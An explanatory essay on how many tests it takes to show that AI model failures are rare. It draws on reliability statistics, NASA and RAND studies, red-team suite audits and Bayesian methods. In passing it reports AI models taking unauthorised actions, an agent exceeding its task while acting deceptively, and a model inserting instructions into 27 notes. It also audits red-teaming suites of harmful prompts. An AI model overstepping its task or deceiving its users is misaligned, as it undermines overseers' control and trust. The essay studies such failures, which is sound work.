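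A low withdrawal rate can also mean that a developer overlooks or tolerates faults. Standards change over time too. OpenAI now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, and it says its new requirements slow releases. If a stricter standard leads it to hold back more models, the measured rate of broken versions will rise even if the models are no worse than before.

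"Critical" can mean different things even within one company. OpenAI uses it to grade the severity of incidents, but in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) it describes how capable a model is at finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the critical level and needed stronger safeguards, and released it two days later. A critical capability is a reason for caution, but it doesn't mean the version is broken.

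Published incidents are more numerous, but they may not avoid these problems. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its models took unauthorised actions or failed to follow instructions. Forlini reports that most happened in May or June. The four newest reports all concern June, and OpenAI graded two of them critical.

Nobody outside OpenAI can turn these reports into a failure rate, because the company hasn't said how much use they came from. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's warning that the reports don't reflect how often such behaviour occurs across its models. Dividing 19 by the number of released versions would also be wrong, because many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release.

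The number of incidents is uncertain. OpenAI found three of the four newest cases only in August or September, at least two months after they happened. The small number of cases since June could therefore mean that its new controls work, or that it hasn't yet found the later incidents. The count also depends on how OpenAI groups incidents. In one case Martin describes, OpenAI found that a model had inserted instructions into 27 notes, and it published them as a single incident.

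OpenAI also decides which cases to publish. Under the framework it introduced in September 2026, any employee can propose a case, but technical staff make the decision. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026), a case needn't have harmed anyone or be part of a pattern. That makes the record more informative, but the count can rise because the company reports more cases, even if its models misbehave no more often. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* points out that the process is still internal and voluntary.

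Other collections define incidents differently. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and acted deceptively. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven choices in designing a reporting system, including who reports, what kind of event counts and whether harm must have occurred. Two developers with identical models could therefore publish very different totals. To compare them, an outsider would need a common definition of an incident, the number of tasks each developer monitored and an estimate of the share of incidents each developer's monitors miss.

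## How many tests does it take to show that failures are rare?

Records of past releases are too sparse for a developer to estimate how likely the next version is to be critically broken, so the developer has to test the version itself. If it passes every test, the developer can put an upper limit on how often it fails, but can't conclude that it never fails. The limit gets lower as the number of tests grows.

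### The zero-failure rule

If a version fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. A version that fails on 1 request in 100 would pass 100 tests in a row 37% of the time, so passing 100 tests is weak evidence that the failure rate is lower than that. It would pass 299 in a row only 5% of the time, so if a version passes all 299, the team can say with 95% confidence that the version's failure rate is below 1 in 100.

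In general, a clean run rules out a failure rate of p or more with confidence 1 − α once

(1 − p)^n ≤ α, or n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, 95% confidence takes about 3/p tests, and 99% confidence takes about 4.6/p. Conversely, after n tests without a failure, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975.

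The 95% describes the test, not the version. If a team tested many versions whose failure rates were all exactly at the limit, one in 20 would pass. As with A/B tests, the share of passing versions that are bad also depends on how many of the tested versions were bad. If 95% of candidates have failure rates at the limit and the rest practically never fail, about half of those that pass will be bad.

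A team can also decide in advance to accept a failure or two. The chance of at most one failure in n tests is about e^(−np)·(1 + np), which falls to 5% when np is 4.74. For at most two failures, np has to be 6.30. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency, lists these factors for several confidence levels. At 95% they give the following numbers of tests:

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure allowed | Two failures allowed |
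|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million | 63 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 470 million | 630 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

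Each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as many tests to show as the one before, so Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work can't hold for this kind of testing.

The team has to fix the number of allowed failures before it starts. Suppose it plans a zero-failure test, sees one failure and then extends the test to the length that allows one. A version whose failure rate is exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. The allowance also covers only failures that the team doesn't repair, because a repair creates a new version and the earlier tests may no longer count.

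### Short tests reject good versions

A version can be better than required and still fail the test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it passes a zero-failure test only 22% of the time. The table shows how the chance of passing rises as the team allows more failures, again at 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
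|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 39% | 97% |
| 10 | 17/p | 77% | over 99.9% |

*Reliability Test Planning for Mean Time Between Failures* (Kensler, 2014) describes the same problem in US military testing. In its example, a new drone has to average 100 hours of flight between failures, and the testers want 80% confidence that it does. A popular rule of thumb is to test for three times the required average, here 300 hours, and allow one failure. A drone that averages 200 hours between failures passes this test only about 56% of the time, and a drone would have to average 364 hours to have an 80% chance of passing. If the testers instead fly for 908 hours and allow six failures, the 200-hour drone has an 83% chance of passing.

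Kensler concludes that a short test may not save effort overall, because engineers have to build a much better product to pass it. For AI developers, a short test raises f, the share of candidates that fail and send the team back to the start. Zero-failure tests can show with the least effort that a version is good enough, but only if it is far better than it has to be.

### Bounding, estimating and comparing

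A zero-failure test gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. Estimating the rate takes many more tests, because the team has to see failures to count them. If it expects x failures, chance typically moves the count by about √x, so the relative error is about 1/√x. Getting the error down to 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) states that for a failure rate of 10^(−r), an error of 10% takes 10^(r+2) tests. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that is 10 million tests. Even then, the estimate will be off by more than 10% about a third of the time. To be within 10% with 95% confidence, the team needs (1.96/0.1)², or about 384 failures, which takes about 38 million tests.

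A bound shouldn't be used as an estimate, because the true rate may be far lower. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but it could be 1 in a million. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how regulators' guidance uses the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that doctors report only after a drug is on sale. This can make some of them look more common than they are.

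Developers often want to show instead that a new version fails less often than the old one, or less often than a fixed benchmark rate. Using a fixed benchmark takes fewer tests because the team tests only one system. By Kensler's method, the team runs 19.4/p tests, where p is the benchmark failure rate, and can conclude with 95% confidence that the new version is better if it fails at most 12 times. A version that fails half as often as the benchmark has at least an 80% chance of passing.

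If the old version's failure rate is also uncertain, the team has to test both. For small failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of tests on each version, at the same confidence and with the same 80% chance of success, is about

n = 6.2·(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)².

The number of tests needed depends on the square of the difference between the two failure rates, so small improvements are very hard to confirm. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a team needs 3,679 tests of each version to show that a new version has cut failures from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. Showing that a single version's failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes only 299 tests.

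For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the different goals take these numbers of tests:

| Goal | Tests |
|---|---|
| Show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, with no failures | 300,000 |
| The same, with an 80% chance of passing if the true rate is half that | 1.9 million |
| Show that a new version has halved an old version's rate of 1 in 100,000, testing both | 7.4 million |
| Estimate the rate with a typical error of 10% | 10 million |
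| Estimate the rate to within 10% with 95% confidence | 38 million |

A team that releases many versions, each slightly better or worse than the last, can check that each version's failure rate stays below a fixed limit, but it can rarely confirm from tests alone that a rare failure has become rarer. Several small regressions could each go unnoticed until together they push the failure rate over the limit.

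Researchers are looking for ways to measure rare failures with less testing. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) and *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describe methods that concentrate testing where failures seem likely.

### NASA and one failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers had to deal with these numbers long before AI developers did. Butler and Finelli's NASA study, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined software that lives depend on, such as flight controls. The usual targets for such systems are failure probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours.

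Butler and Finelli give the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing over ten hours, or one failure in ten billion hours on average. If ten copies ran without a break, the first failure would take 114,155 years on average. With 10,000 copies, it would still take 114 years. To show this failure rate with 95% confidence, the test would have to run three times as long without a failure. They note that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

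Engineers had hoped to get around this in two ways. The first was to extrapolate from progress during debugging. In an earlier experiment, researchers repaired the bugs in a program one at a time. The chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth, and on the fitted trend each repair divided it by about four. If the trend continued that far, a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would reach the target after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. For six programs in the same experiment, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years. On the first program's trend, each extra nine takes only one or two repairs, which fits Karpathy's rule, but with each nine, finding the next bug takes ten times as much testing.

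The other idea was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority result, so that the system fails only if at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails on one run in a million, and the failures are independent, the system fails on about 3 runs in a trillion. At one run per second, that is about 1 failure in 100 million hours. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be as high as 1%.

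Experiments have not supported the assumption that versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For very reliable systems, testing can't show whether failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300. The same problem arises when developers use one AI model to check another, since both models can miss the same errors.

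Language models are much easier to test than aircraft, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If 1,000 copies each take ten seconds to answer a request, 300,000 tests take 50 minutes and 3 billion take just under a year. For an agent whose typical task takes an hour, 300,000 tests take about 12 days. Butler and Finelli's argument is therefore weaker when a developer only needs to show a moderately low rate of failures per request. It is just as strong for robots and cars, which have to be tested in real time unless a simulator can replace real-world tests.

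Someone also has to decide whether each answer is right. Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes much longer than running the program. At one minute per answer, a person would need 5,000 hours to check 300,000 answers and 50 million hours to check 3 billion. Large test series for language models depend on automatic scoring.

### RAND and 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind is about self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out how far these cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They used US figures for 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The times in the table assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

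| Kind of failure | Bound the rate at the human level, with no failures | Estimate the rate to within 20% | Show a rate 20% below the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

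The figures for all three goals assume 95% confidence, and those in the last column also assume an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With a 50% chance, the 11 billion miles for deaths would fall to 5 billion. If the cars were 5% safer than humans instead of 20%, confirming it would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years.

The distance of 275 million miles for deaths is a best case, because it assumes that no one dies during the test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance and would have only a 5% chance of having none. A fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance.

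The confidence level also makes a large difference. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. At that level, 64 million miles without a death would be enough, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have an even chance of passing.

The human benchmark is uncertain. One study that Kalra and Paddock cite suggests that about 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. The benchmark also changes over time. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. At the national estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, the zero-failure distance is 294 million miles. Allowing for uncertainty about the human rate would increase the distance needed for a comparison.

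The distances in the table are still valid, but the times are out of date. In 2016, a fleet of 100 self-driving cars was larger than any that Kalra and Paddock knew of, and Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has now driven more than 100 million miles autonomously. A fleet of 2,000 cars driving at RAND's pace would cover 275 million miles in seven or eight months. It would still need about 26 years to show a 20% lower death rate, and few developers would leave their software unchanged even for eight months.

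Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety" and also need other kinds of evidence. That conclusion is strongest for deaths, since a large fleet could drive the number of miles they calculated for crashes and injuries.

### An audit of red-team test suites

Red-teaming means trying to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. Developers often red-team a language model by sending it a published suite of harmful requests and counting the harmful answers. Kaur's audit applies the zero-failure rule to eight suites used to support claims that a model is safe.

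If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance that a suite of n prompts produces no failures is (1 − p)^n. For a model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000, that chance is 73% with StrongREJECT (313 prompts), 59% with AdvBench (520 prompts) and 12% with the largest suite (2,100 prompts). At a rate of 1 in 100, a suite needs at least 299 prompts to keep the chance below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have that many.

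| True rate of harmful answers | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

The percentages in the table are the chances of finding nothing, calculated only from the number of prompts and from harm rates that Kaur assumed rather than measured. The suites also test different things. XSTest, for instance, uses harmless prompts to check whether a model refuses too much. The audit therefore shows what suites of these sizes can detect, but it doesn't assess the quality of their prompts.

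Kaur also calculates how much a result should change someone's mind. Suppose the rate of harmful answers is either p or half of p. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. For n prompts without a harmful answer, the ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

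With exactly one harmful answer, it is 2·[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^(n−1), because that answer is twice as likely at the higher rate while the other n − 1 results are clean. For someone who starts out thinking the two rates equally likely, a test with 520 prompts has the following effect:

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Chance of the higher rate after a clean test | After one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
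| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 200 | 1 in 400 | 21% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 49% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 50% | 67% |

When harm is rare, a clean test is almost no evidence of which rate is correct, because it is very likely under both. A single harmful answer still raises the chance of the higher rate from 50% to about 67%. The two results are equally strong evidence when p is about 0.69/n, which is 1 in 750 for 520 prompts. One failure is stronger evidence at lower rates, and Kaur finds that a clean test is stronger at higher ones.

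A clean test outweighs a single failure that favours the higher rate only when the higher rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. Once the higher rate is above about 1 in 375, one harmful answer in 520 also favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would usually have produced more. Both results in the top row of the table therefore favour the lower rate.

The comparison also changes if the question is whether the model can produce a certain harmful answer at all. This is often the relevant question for a critical failure, where one confirmed case may be enough to stop a release. Reproducing the answer with a method that gives a false alarm 1% of the time provides a likelihood ratio of 100 in favor of the model being able to produce it. No realistic number of clean tests provides comparable evidence that it can't.

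The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, the likelihood ratio has to fall to 0.01. That takes 915 clean prompts when the higher rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 when it is 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the most a suite could feasibly contain, and concludes that clean tests can't establish safety for much rarer harms. That limit is an assumption, and developers with automatic scoring can run far more tests. It may be harder to write that many prompts that are really different from each other.

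### When the assumptions fail

All these numbers depend on the tests being independent and representative of real use, and on the team recognising every failure. None of these assumptions is fully true in practice.

Test prompts often come in families that share a template, and a model that handles one prompt in a family will probably handle the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones. With families of 25, they count as about 153, and the upper confidence bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures is about 2%, compared with about 0.6% for 520 independent prompts. Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate when failures are rare.

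Repeating a prompt causes the same difficulty. Kaur's example is a 2023 report on Anthropic's model Claude 2, which gave answers judged harmful on four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and about half the answers to one of the four prompts were harmful. The report didn't give the total number of harmful answers, so a reader can estimate the share of prompts that lead to harmful answers but not the share of answers that are harmful.

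Even independent tests can have the wrong mix of requests. Suppose a model fails only on requests to delete files, which make up 1% of the tests but 5% of real use. A clean run of 3,000 tests then bounds the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 for the test mix, but only at 1 in 200 in real use. Tests that include no such requests give no bound on the failure rate in real use, however many are run. Kaur compared two red-team suites with 9,089 real user requests and found that the suites' prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the requests. A clean result on these suites therefore can't be read as a failure rate for ordinary use. The suites may still be good tests of deliberate attacks, for which there was no large public collection to compare them with.

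How often a model fails can depend on its settings as well as the prompt. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled many answers to a single prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. Test results at one temperature may therefore not hold if the developer releases the model at another.

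Scoring errors can make failures look rarer or more common than they are. If the scorer catches only a share d of failures, the visible failure rate is d·p, and a zero-failure test needs 3/(d·p) tests. A scorer that catches half of the failures therefore doubles the number of tests needed. If the scorer misses a whole kind of failure, the result is no evidence about how rare that kind is. OpenAI's required tests had this problem with sycophancy, which none of them measured. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial with no reported side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

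False alarms become a problem as the target gets stricter. Suppose a scorer wrongly marks 1 good answer in 1,000 as harmful. It would raise an average of three false alarms in a series of 3,000 tests, so even a perfect version would fail the series 95% of the time. People can check three answers by hand, but with 3 million tests they would have to check about 3,000. They would then be tempted to make the scorer more lenient, which could hide the few real failures the tests were meant to find.

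## How much must be tested again after each change?

A test result describes the version tested. Any later change may add a fault that the earlier tests could not have found, so on a strict reading every change resets the count of clean tests to zero. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, comes close to this reading. According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), it accepts a record of past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. On the strict reading, a developer that needs 300,000 clean tests per version and releases a version every two weeks would have to run 7.8 million tests a year.

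Salako and colleagues consider this too harsh, because a small change rarely makes a system much less reliable. The old evidence is still useful, but it is hard to say how useful.

### Retesting after a repair

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The operator wanted 99% confidence that the software failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, where each emergency is one demand. Meeting this target takes 4,603 simulated demands without a failure by the zero-failure rule, or 6,636 in total if the test allows one failure. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives the same target for Sizewell B, a British reactor.

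However, the regulator would not license software with a known fault, so engineers had to repair it after any failure. The regulator would then count only the demands handled without failure since the last repair. The simplest procedure would be to restart the same test after each repair.

A team that starts the test again after each failure could keep repeating it until the software passes by chance. Software that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing each time, and a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts. Starting again also ignores earlier results, even though a failure early in the first test suggests that the software is poor.

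Littlewood and Wright therefore count every demand and every failure since testing began. They start from a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After j failures in N demands, the probability of each failure rate p is proportional to p^j·(1 − p)^(N−j). Testing ends when the probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 is at least 99%.

Under this rule, if the software fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version has to handle another 5,635 demands without failing. If it fails on the last demand of the first test, the repaired version has to handle only 2,033 more. A late failure therefore makes the next test easier than the first, which Littlewood and Wright consider a weakness.

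They prefer a rule based on the chance of no failures in the next m demands. After N demands without a failure, this chance is (N + 1)/(N + m + 1). After 4,602 demands without a failure, it is 99% for the next 46 demands but only 82% for the next 1,000. The table compares the two rules.

| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Total demands for a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46 |
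|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

With the second rule, even a failure on the last demand of the first test leads to a slightly longer second test, of 4,627 demands.

Neither rule allows a shorter test because a fault was repaired. Engineers know that they have removed a fault, but not how much of the failure rate it caused. Faults can differ by several orders of magnitude in how much they add to the failure rate, so the one they removed may have mattered very little. In the NASA debugging experiment, the researchers knew how much each repair had helped only because they measured the failure rate again after each one.

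A repair can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one. Littlewood and Wright admit that their rules don't cover this, because they assume the failure rate stays the same throughout. The danger is probably greater for a language model than for hand-written software, since retraining changes parameters the model uses for many other tasks.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A uniform prior is a stronger assumption than it seems. It implies, for example, that the software is as likely to fail on more than half of all demands as on fewer than half. When tests produce few or no failures, such details of the prior can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids relying on them because it requires only a limited belief from the assessor and assumes the worst about everything else.

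Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to deaths caused by self-driving cars. The aim is to show that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, whose rate p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The method has three steps.

1. The assessor states a limited belief. In the main example, this is 90% confidence (θ) that the car has reached its engineering goal (ε), a death rate 100 times lower than the human one. The assessor also sets a best possible rate of one death per million billion miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail.
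2. Many priors fit this belief, and the assessor takes the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. If nobody has died, that prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and 10% just above the human rate. A car in the second group is too dangerous, but only just, so it is as hard as possible to detect.
3. The assessor updates this prior on the miles driven. After n miles without a death, confidence in the claim is

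θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Solving for the distance that gives confidence c leads to approximately

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

If the assessor is 95% confident that the car has reached the goal, the formula gives 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million in RAND's calculation. At 50% confidence it gives 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure, and at 10% it gives 476 million.

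RAND's 95% confidence describes how demanding the test is, while the Bayesian 95% is the probability that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, given the assessor's initial belief. The assessor was already at least 90% sure of this before the first mile, and 69 million miles of driving raise that to 95%. The reduction in test miles is therefore only as well justified as the initial belief.

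Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the assessor's 90% confidence that the car meets its engineering goal on a simple safety system, separate from the neural networks, that can stop the car and that engineers can check by conventional methods. Justifying 90% confidence in a neural network alone would be much harder. In either case, no amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

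After one death, showing human-level safety would take about 1.6 billion miles by the paper's general formula, compared with about 435 million in a classical test that allows one failure. The distance is so long because the least favourable prior now puts the 90% at the best possible rate, where a death is almost impossible, so the death is very strong evidence against the car. The choice of best possible rate hardly matters while nobody has died, but it can matter a great deal after the first death. If the assessor had set it a thousand times higher, the distance would be about 920 million miles.

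Three other papers extend the method. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates a worst-case chance that software will run without failure in future. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the assumption that tests are independent, which is doubtful when prompts share a template. If the records don't show which kinds of failure occurred, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses the lowest confidence that any possible combination of failures would give.

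### When old evidence counts for a new version

Zhao and colleagues also calculate how far an updated car has to drive if the old version has a clean record. The assessor now adds a second belief, the probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show human-level safety. The new version then needs the following distance:

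| Confidence that the new version is no worse (φ) | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A doubt of only 1% requires 19 million miles of driving. At 80%, the new version has to drive further than the 69 million miles it would need with no credit for the old record, because the assessor's 90% belief in the engineering goal covers only the old version. An assessor who can justify the same belief about the new version would do better to test it from scratch.

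A longer clean record doesn't always help. The assumptions don't rule out that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is too dangerous. A very long clean record makes it more likely that the old version was almost perfect, and under the least favourable prior, that also makes it more likely that the new one is dangerous.

Salako and colleagues let the assessor hold the 90% belief about both versions. With the human rate rounded to one death per 100 million miles, a new version tested from scratch needs 75.5 million miles of driving. If the assessor is 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the old one has driven 75.5 million miles, their formula reduces this to about 51 million. The most helpful amount of old driving is 460 million miles, and the new version then still needs about 17 million.

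The assessor has to justify φ as well. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system. Unless the monitor causes failures, the new system can fail only where the old one would have failed. Fixing a known defect is weaker evidence, and the assessor should ask how often similar fixes have made a system worse.

For an AI agent, adding a filter that blocks file deletion is similar to adding the monitor. It is much harder to argue that retraining the agent's model won't make it worse. OpenAI has withdrawn or shelved roughly one version in 20, and a version can also be worse than its predecessor without being bad enough to withdraw. On this rough evidence, 95% would be a generous value of φ for a retrained model, and 99% would need special justification.

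*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that using what is known about the old version's failure rate as the prior for the new one gives optimistic results, even if the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the old version fails on 1 request in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it fails on 1 in 10. The new version has the same failure rate in the first case but fails on only 1 in 500 in the second. After 100 clean tests of the new version, someone using the old prior would practically rule out the bad case and expect 1 failure in 10,000 requests. The correct figure is 2.6, because a version that fails on 1 in 500 requests would usually pass 100 tests, while one that fails on 1 in 10 almost never would.

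### Extrapolating from a falling failure rate

Self-driving software changes throughout road testing, so engineers also try to forecast its reliability from the trend in failures. A reliability growth model predicts the distance to the next failure from the distances between earlier ones, on the assumption that engineers try to fix each fault.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied eight such models to 51 months of Waymo's test reports. The reports contained 528 takeovers, in which control passed from the car to the human safety driver. Waymo had published only monthly totals, so the team placed the takeovers at random points within each month. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After the team corrected them for their past errors, most predicted a median distance of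 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover.

A forecast like this can help a company plan its road tests, but it is a poor guide to safety. Drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger, and sometimes miss a danger that happens to pass without harm. As the car improves, they may also trust it more and watch the road less, so takeovers could fall faster than dangerous situations do. If the public judges a company by its takeover rate, the company also has an incentive to reduce takeovers rather than danger.

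Even with a perfect record of dangerous situations, the forecast for the latest update would be based entirely on failures of earlier versions. If an update shortened the average distance between takeovers from 7,500 miles to 1,000, new takeovers would soon reveal the problem. But if it raised the death rate from one per 100 million miles to one per 20 million, the fleet would drive 20 million miles on average before the first death.

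Predictions from development records, such as how often engineers find defects, have a similarly poor reputation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a document that offers no guidance on such methods because their results didn't deserve confidence.

### How many tests it takes to compare two versions

A developer can also compare the new version with the old one directly. If both versions answer the same questions, only the questions on which their results differ show which is better. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of questions. At 5% significance and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it is equivalent to

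N = 7.85·(d − δ²) / δ²,

where d is the share of questions whose result changes in either direction, and δ is the difference in accuracy. If 10% of results change, detecting a drop of one percentage point takes about 7,800 questions.

| Drop in accuracy | 5% of results change | 10% of results change | 20% of results change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 970 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
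| 0.5 points | 15,700 | 31,400 | 62,800 |

Many published tests are smaller than this. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, 32 results changed between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. With that many changes, the test can reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, so the measured gain of 1.2 points may be due to chance. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) found the same problem in tests that ask questions about long videos. A test with 200 questions could reliably detect only differences of at least 8 to 10 points, while papers in the field report gains of 1 to 5.

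Larger tests can also have too few questions to tell similar models apart. Kotawala examined the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too narrow for a test of that size to detect reliably. The number rose to six when Kotawala accounted for results tending to be similar within a subject.

Comparing rates of critical failure takes far more tests. Suppose an update raises the rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000 requests. If each version gets different requests, detecting the increase takes about 235,000 tests of each. This calculation uses 7.85 instead of the 6.2 in the earlier formula for comparing failure rates, because the test looks for a change in either direction. Giving both versions the same requests reduces the number needed if they tend to fail on the same ones. In the best case, where the new version fails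 on every request that the old one failed on, about 78,000 requests are enough.

### Using the same test set again

Developers often test every new version on the same set of questions. This makes versions easier to compare, but the test gradually becomes less trustworthy. Each accepted change influences the next proposal, so the versions adapt to the peculiarities of that test set.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* tested an agent that spent 200 rounds improving a program for classifying forest types. When the agent kept whatever scored best on the same 2,000 examples each round, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on fresh data, depending on how the agent searched for changes.

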